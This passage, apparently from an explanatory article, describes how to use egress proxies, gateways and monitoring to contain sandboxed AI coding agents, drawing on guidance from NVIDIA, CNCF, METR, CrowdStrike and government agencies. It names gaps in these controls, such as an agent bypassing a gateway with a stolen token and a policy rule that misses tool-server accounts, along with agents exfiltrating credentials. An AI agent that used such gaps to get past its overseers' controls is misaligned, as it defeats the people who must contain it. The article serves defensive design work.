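| CNCF | The only route in or out, as one layer of a larger defence | Barrier for destinations, and a source of records |
| Podala Narasimha | An exception for sandboxes that normally have no internet access | Barrier for that access, with human approval |
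| Australian Signals Directorate | One of several overlapping controls wherever information enters or leaves | Never the sole barrier |

NVIDIA's AI Red Team makes egress control mandatory but only recommends a virtual machine. This priority makes sense for agents on developers' own computers, where the agent can already reach valuable files and sending them out is the most direct attack. But the team also only recommends blocking the agent from reading files outside its workspace. A company that adopted just the mandatory controls could leave login keys readable, with egress control as the sole barrier to their theft. Companies should treat the file restrictions as mandatory too.

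The CNCF post describes a small demonstration on one Kubernetes machine. All traffic to and from the agent passes through NGINX, a widely used web server and proxy, and firewall rules drop any traffic that tries to bypass it. NGINX logs each request in a standard format that existing monitoring tools can read. The post presents the proxy as one layer of defence and warns that operators must secure and monitor it too.

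Mature software is a sensible answer to worries about young code, but operators should check the age of the particular feature they plan to use. NGINX's forward-proxy function, which handles outgoing requests, may be much newer than the rest of NGINX. NGINX's own products for Kubernetes did not yet have it when the post appeared.

In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can't contact the Kubernetes control system directly. It sends each tool call to a gateway, a kind of proxy, which checks the arguments. The control system then checks the resulting change against its own rules. The design deliberately includes both checks because the gateway has more information about the request, but an agent with a stolen token might bypass it.

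The paper's sample configuration shows how such a backup can fail unnoticed. The sample rule applies only to accounts in the agents' section of the cluster, but in the proposed design, tool servers in a different section make the changes using their own accounts. The paper presents its samples as illustrations and elsewhere recommends covering both sets of accounts. Still, an operator who copied the rule unchanged would have a second layer that didn't check the requests it was meant to. Testing that layer with the gateway switched off would reveal the mistake.

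Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design stops attacks. The paper is more useful for showing where each rule could go, which can depend on the platform. In some configurations, Kubernetes services from Microsoft and Google can filter traffic by hostname without a separate proxy. Amazon's own network rules can't, so an operator there needs either additional software or a proxy that all traffic must use.

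The six agencies are more cautious about the work itself, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. That would probably rule out the customer database. They also want a person to approve actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes "network egress" as one of their examples. A person couldn't usefully approve every package download a coding agent makes, so it makes more sense to require approval for new destinations and unusual transfers.

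### How each role should fail

If the proxy is the only barrier to an outcome, it has to fail closed, because letting traffic continue without it makes that outcome possible. CrowdStrike treats a configuration that won't load as a fatal error, so the agent never runs under an empty set of rules. It also treats a request for human approval as refused if nobody answers.

Stopping everything disrupts work, and agents can cause that disruption themselves, as OpenAI's did when they overloaded the package service. If 50 agents share one proxy, any of them might be able to halt the work of the other 49. Hawk limits the disruption by running a separate proxy for each test sample.

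In the government guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that agents should stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, but also that systems should keep working partially when some functions fail. Using the proxy as a barrier reconciles these seemingly conflicting aims, because the agent can lose its network connection and continue with work that doesn't need one, such as running tests on files it already has. If the model runs elsewhere, the agent would need a separate channel to it, like the one Hawk provides.

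A detector may fail open only if the controls beneath it are enough to support every safety claim. This is difficult when the detector is part of the only route out, because traffic can continue without it only if there is a way around it, which would be an unmediated route to the internet.

A better arrangement is to split the proxy into two parts. A small program forwards traffic according to fixed rules and always fails closed. A separate model examines the requests that those rules permit. If the model stops responding, the forwarder can continue without it. This arrangement works only if no safety claim relies on the model.

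Staff need to know when a control stops working, whatever its role. A day without alerts could mean that nothing happened or that the detector crashed. The company can have a test program inside the sandbox send a forbidden but harmless request every five minutes, and have a separate system check that the proxy refuses it, since a broken proxy can't reliably report its own failure. If an alarm sounds after two missing refusals in a row, staff will learn of a complete failure within about ten minutes.

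The company can also compare records from different systems. If the firewall counts 10,000 connections to the proxy and the proxy's log contains only 6,000, the log is probably incomplete. According to TechInformed, the six agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems for such cross-checks and want a person to review any request to delete logs.

According to METR's documentation, the log of Hawk's proxy can lose records, but the proxy enforces its rules even when the log fails. That is fine for a barrier, but an investigator shouldn't treat the log as complete. Some of Hawk's virtual machines also record every program the agent starts, and halt if they lose a record. METR has not managed to produce that failure in testing, and no alarm covers it. Halting is the safe response, but without an alarm, staff could mistake it for an ordinary crash and miss a sign of tampering.

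### From reporting to blocking to barrier

A new rule can start in report-only mode, where the proxy logs the requests it would have refused. The company can later let the rule block requests and may eventually rely on it as a barrier, but each step needs different evidence.

| Step | Evidence needed | What the company can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | The relevant traffic reaches the proxy, and test violations appear in the log | Staff can see some violations |
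| Blocking | The rule rarely refuses legitimate work, and someone can fix mistakes quickly | The rule stops a measured share of test violations |
| Barrier | The proxy passes the barrier test and fails closed when staff deliberately break it | The named outcome can't happen while the stated assumptions hold |

A simple calculation gives a rough length for a report-only trial. If a rule wrongly flags none of n legitimate requests, its false-alarm rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 legitimate requests without a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the requests are independent and resemble future ones, so 3,000 repetitions of one package download would prove very little.

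A rule that catches all 300 test violations probably misses fewer than 1% of violations like those in the test. This is useful evidence if the rule serves as a detector, but Anderson's objection to relying on tests still applies if it serves as a barrier. That use therefore requires more test results and an examination of the design and code, even if the software doesn't change.

Drawing on Hawk's checks on new containers, METR advises operators to run typical jobs from start to finish, including cleanup, before changing rules from warnings to refusals. A rule that refuses a routine update during cleanup can prevent a job from ever completing. Existing containers that nobody changes during the trial don't appear in its records, so METR recommends checking them with a dry run. A proxy trial can similarly miss jobs that run only once a month.

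In report-only mode, Hawk's violations appear as a particular note in the audit log. Once the rule starts blocking requests, the violations appear as rejected requests instead, without the note, so an alert that looked only for the note would stop working. Operators should therefore send a test violation after every change of mode.

This gradual approach is dangerous when nothing else prevents the harm. If an agent with private code starts work behind a report-only proxy, the company might discover a leak only after it has happened. The company should instead begin by blocking everything except a few necessary requests, then add permissions as it gathers evidence. It can also run the trial on public code. For agents generally, the six agencies likewise recommend starting with limited access and independence, increasing both in phases, and reducing them after failures.

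### When to reopen the decision

The choice of role depends on facts that can change without anyone touching the proxy. A public repository may become private, or the code host may add a new way for users to upload files. Either change could make a proxy that was meant to be a detector the sole barrier.

The company should go through the procedure again after any of these events:

- the agent gains a new tool, credential or destination
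- more sensitive data enters the sandbox
- the company changes the proxy, its rules or the isolation beneath it
- the company switches to a more capable model
- a backup control stops something that the proxy should have refused

New tools are easy to overlook because some, like Cowork's local tool servers, run outside the sandbox. Docker advises users to treat such servers as trusted parts of their own computer. CrowdStrike won't approve a system that gives the agent a new way to act until a matching check is in place.

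Some of this review can happen automatically. Hawk rejects any new setting or container field that its developers haven't examined, even if a routine software update introduced it. Podala Narasimha recommends that the gateway store a fingerprint of each tool's description when someone approves it, then isolate the tool if the description changes. The company could do the same for a proxy by recording the versions, allowlist and token permissions that its safety claim depends on, and blocking new jobs from starting if any of them change.

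If a review finds that the proxy no longer passes the test for a barrier, the company has to reclassify it as a detector. That doesn't make the agent any safer, so the company also has to either remove the access that depended on the proxy, or withdraw the claim and tell the people who were relying on it.
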